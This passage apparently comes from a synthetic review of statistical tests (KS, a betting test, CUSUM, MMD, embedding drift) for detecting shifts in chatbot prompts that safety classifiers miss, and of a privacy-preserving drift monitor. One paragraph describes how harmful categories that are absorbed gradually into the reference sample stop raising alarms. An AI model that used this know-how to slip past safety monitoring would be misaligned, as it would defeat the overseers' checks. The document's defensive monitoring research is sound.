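An earlier version of Leong's paper reported that a betting test, whose wealth grows as evidence of a shift accumulates, detected weak shifts better than KS. In the repeated experiment, when 30% of the prompts were new, the betting test detected the shift in all ten streams and KS detected it in only four.

However, KS used a reference sample of only 100 scores, while the betting test used the mean of 500. This gave KS a threshold of 0.292. At a mixing share of 30%, the expected gap is at most 0.30, so KS could barely detect the shift even under the best conditions. When Leong gave KS the same 500 scores, its threshold fell to 0.187 and it detected the shift in all ten streams.

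| Share of new prompts | KS delay with 500 reference scores | Betting test delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72 prompts | 123 prompts |
| 50% | 61 prompts | 84 prompts |
| 100% | 45 prompts | 54 prompts |

Leong withdrew the claim. Across all four classifiers, KS with the larger reference took an average of 27.5 prompts to detect a sudden shift, and the betting test took 35.7. However, the betting test was faster in four of the twelve combinations of classifier and shift.

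The betting test also benefits from a larger reference, because its guarantee assumes that the normal mean is known exactly. In simulated streams of 500 prompts without a shift, it raised a false alarm in at most 0.8% of streams when given the true mean, and in 1.0% to 4.5% when given an estimate from 500 scores. With an estimate from 2,000 scores, the range was 0.2% to 2.2%. The chatbot company has 200 reference scores, so collecting more would probably help more than changing the test.

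### Harmless traffic that varies

Those reference scores also have to come from traffic like that which the system receives. Leong's harmless prompts had all come from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training safety classifiers, whereas a real chatbot receives many kinds of harmless prompt. To imitate that variety, Leong built a mixture of 3,768 prompts. About half came from WildGuardMix and a quarter from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations with an assistant. The rest were multi-turn conversations, creative writing and a little code.

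On this mixture, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate with DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. After Leong recalibrated the threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic, the rate fell to 2.6%. The extra alarms were correct in the sense that the scores' distribution did differ from the one used for calibration, but the company would still count them as false because the prompts were harmless.

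The experiment probably understates the problem. Leong removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, which included 62% of the creative writing. A live monitor has no labels to identify which high scores are mistakes, so those prompts would stay in the stream and move the scores further from the reference.

Mixed traffic also casts doubt on CUSUM's strong results with weak shifts. Its false-alarm rate on the mixture rose to 100% in one run, but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment. Leong could not reconcile the two runs and makes no claim about how CUSUM performs on varied traffic.

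*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) measured the difference between collections of real prompts in 192 settings, with 72 random samples for comparison. The prompts shifted significantly over time, between groups of users and between regions. A reference sample from a short trial with a few users is therefore likely to be too uniform. The company should replace it with prompts from several weeks of live traffic, after checking how well the classifier handles them.

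The check matters because live traffic may already contain the shift that the monitor is supposed to find. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences in which one new category of harm followed another. After each alarm, they repaired the system with labeled examples and added the new category to the reference at the share it had reached. Two sequences ended with a category that raised no alarm. These categories came fourth and fifth, when the reference already contained the earlier ones and a new one no longer changed the monitored counts. By the end of the longest sequence, more than half of the reference was attack material. They used their own monitor rather than KS, but any test that compares new traffic with a reference has the same weakness.

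### Tests on text embeddings

A monitor can also look for changes in the prompts' embeddings, which may differ even when the prompts have the same score. Leong tested this with MMD, which compares whole vectors, on 120 streams covering all four classifiers and three of the shifts. MMD detected every shift after exactly 100 prompts.

These delays can't be compared with those of the KS test. The MMD program started with the first full window of 100 new prompts, so it could not raise an alarm any earlier, whereas the KS test ran on windows that mixed old and new prompts and could respond after 25 prompts. The MMD result does show that 100 harmful prompts are easy to tell from harmless ones in all four embedding spaces, even with thousands of dimensions. There were only 30 unshifted windows per classifier, and MMD raised false alarms in one (3.3%) for each of the two small classifiers, three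 (10%) for Llama Guard and none for ShieldGemma.

A domain classifier, which is trained to tell old embeddings from new ones, can fit its training data well even when there is no shift. For three of the four safety classifiers, a logistic regression separated the old and new embeddings perfectly. But Leong also split harmless prompts at random into groups of 300 and 200 and trained the same kind of regression on their Text-Moderation embeddings. It classified 94% of the training examples correctly, although the groups had no systematic difference. On held-out prompts, its area under the ROC curve was 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. With 768 dimensions and 500 prompts, a linear boundary can fit almost any labels, so accuracy on the training data is not evidence of a shift.

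*Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (Sodar and Sekseria, 2023) compared a reference set of 15,000 news articles about world affairs, business and technology with sets of 5,000 articles in which 0% to 100% were about sports, running each comparison five times. Both MMD and per-dimension KS with the Bonferroni correction detected most shifts of 10%.

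The sets without sports are more informative. If nothing has shifted, p-values should average about 0.5, and the corrected KS p-values should average higher.

| Embedding | KS, no sports | MMD, no sports | KS, 10% sports | MMD, 10% sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts, reduced | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Doc2Vec | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Doc2Vec, reduced with PCA | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

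All the averages without a shift are too low, and MMD with weighted word counts always found a shift when there was none. This is probably because Sodar and Sekseria fitted the embeddings to the reference articles, which causes a slight difference that is significant in samples this large. An embedding model trained on other text avoids this problem. *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (2023) used four such models and found that MMD grew steadily as the mix of two classes moved away from the reference. The four models gave comparable results, though larger models and those trained to represent whole sentences did somewhat better.

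Using a ready-made embedding model creates a different risk, because its makers may update it. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) studied safety classifiers that take embeddings as input. When the embeddings moved by only 1% to 2%, as they might after an update, the classifiers failed while remaining confident. A two-sample test on the embeddings could detect such a change even if users sent the same prompts as before. If the company updates the model on purpose, it has to recompute the reference embeddings with the new version, or every later window will differ from the reference because of the update.

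Zakharov and colleagues also applied their nearest-neighbor test within a single exchange. To detect made-up answers, they compared a language model's internal vectors for the words of the prompt with those for the words of the answer. The test was competitive with kernel methods. Because it is applied to individual answers, it would complement a monitor for aggregate shift but could not replace one.

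### Changes that a broad measure hides

Moderators of online comments face a problem like the company's, since the kinds of abuse change while most comments stay the same. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on older comments from the Civil Comments dataset and applied it to 6,500 comments from 2017. They measured the overall change in the text as the Jensen-Shannon distance between the frequencies of short character sequences. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

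The distance was 0.08, far below the alarm level of 0.30. Yet the share of comments attacking people for their identity had risen by 3.3 percentage points, and the share that were toxic but missed by the classifier had risen from 6.5% to 7.7%. The classifier's average score and the share of comments it flagged had hardly changed.

Xin and colleagues conclude that monitoring overall drift is not enough. Their result for the text distance is weaker than it looks, because they chose the alarm threshold of 0.30 themselves instead of deriving it from a significance test. When they switched to a different dataset of hate speech, the distance was 0.28, still below the alarm threshold, although the share of missed toxic comments had risen by 13 percentage points. A test calibrated on unshifted comments would have had a lower threshold and might have detected both changes. The nearly constant average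 score is better evidence, because no threshold would make a difference of 0.0007 useful. A KS test on the scores could still have found a change in their distribution, but Xin and colleagues did not run one.

Their remedy is to track particular kinds of harm separately. This requires labels for those kinds, which the dataset had because people had annotated it.

### When nobody may read the prompts

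For privacy reasons, some companies can't inspect their users' prompts at all. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, which Microsoft runs in an office software service with hundreds of millions of users. A language model inside the protected environment reads each query and fills in 17 descriptors, such as the user's intent, subject, tone and the kind of document requested. The system adds four descriptors that it can measure directly, such as length and language. Only these 21 descriptors leave the protected environment, and engineers compare their distributions.

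For each descriptor, the system computes the Jensen-Shannon distance between live traffic and a set of test queries. It then shuffles the shares of the test set among the categories many times and averages the resulting distances, to see how far apart the two would be by chance. The alignment score is

alignment = 1 − (actual distance) / (average distance after shuffling),

with negative values set to 0. Suppose 60% of users ask for a report and 40% for a spreadsheet, while the test set has 90% and 10%. The distance is 0.30. Swapping the two shares in the test set would give 0.46, so the average over random shuffles is 0.38, and the alignment is 1 − 0.30/0.38 = 0.21.

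The overall score is a weighted average of the 21 alignments. Experts set the weights, and the system lowers the weight of a descriptor that largely repeats others. For example, if "type of document" already contains half of the information in "file format", the weight of "file format" falls by 40%.

For requests to create Excel files, the team's old, hand-picked test queries had an overall alignment of 0.28 with one week of live traffic in April 2026. Synthetic queries that the system generated to match the traffic reached 0.92. The old queries had made the product look better than it was. On a scale from 1 to 5, a language model judge rated the product's accuracy 4.29 on the old queries and 3.71 on the matched ones.

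Shuffling here moves shares between categories, rather than queries between samples as in a two-sample test, so it gives a scale for the size of a difference but no p-value. That is sensible at this volume of traffic, where a significance test would detect trivial changes every day. But Levit and colleagues report no false-alarm rate or detection delay, and they mainly compare test data with live use, not one period of live use with another. The system's ability to detect a shift over time is therefore untested in the published results. This lack of published testing is common. Naveed and colleagues found that the evidence on monitoring generative AI comes mostly from vendors' claims and other sources outside the academic literature.

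The descriptors also limit what the system can detect. None of the 21 records whether a query is harmful, so a rise in harmful requests would show only if it changed something else, such as the mix of subjects. The labeling model also makes mistakes. When Levit and colleagues turned descriptors into queries and had the model label them again, it often labeled rare emotions such as curiosity as "neutral", which would hide a change in how common they are. Only seven descriptors reliably predicted a user's thumbs up or thumbs down, and each was a weak predictor. A company that wanted to watch for unsafe use would need to add descriptors for it, and could then compare their shares without anyone reading a prompt.
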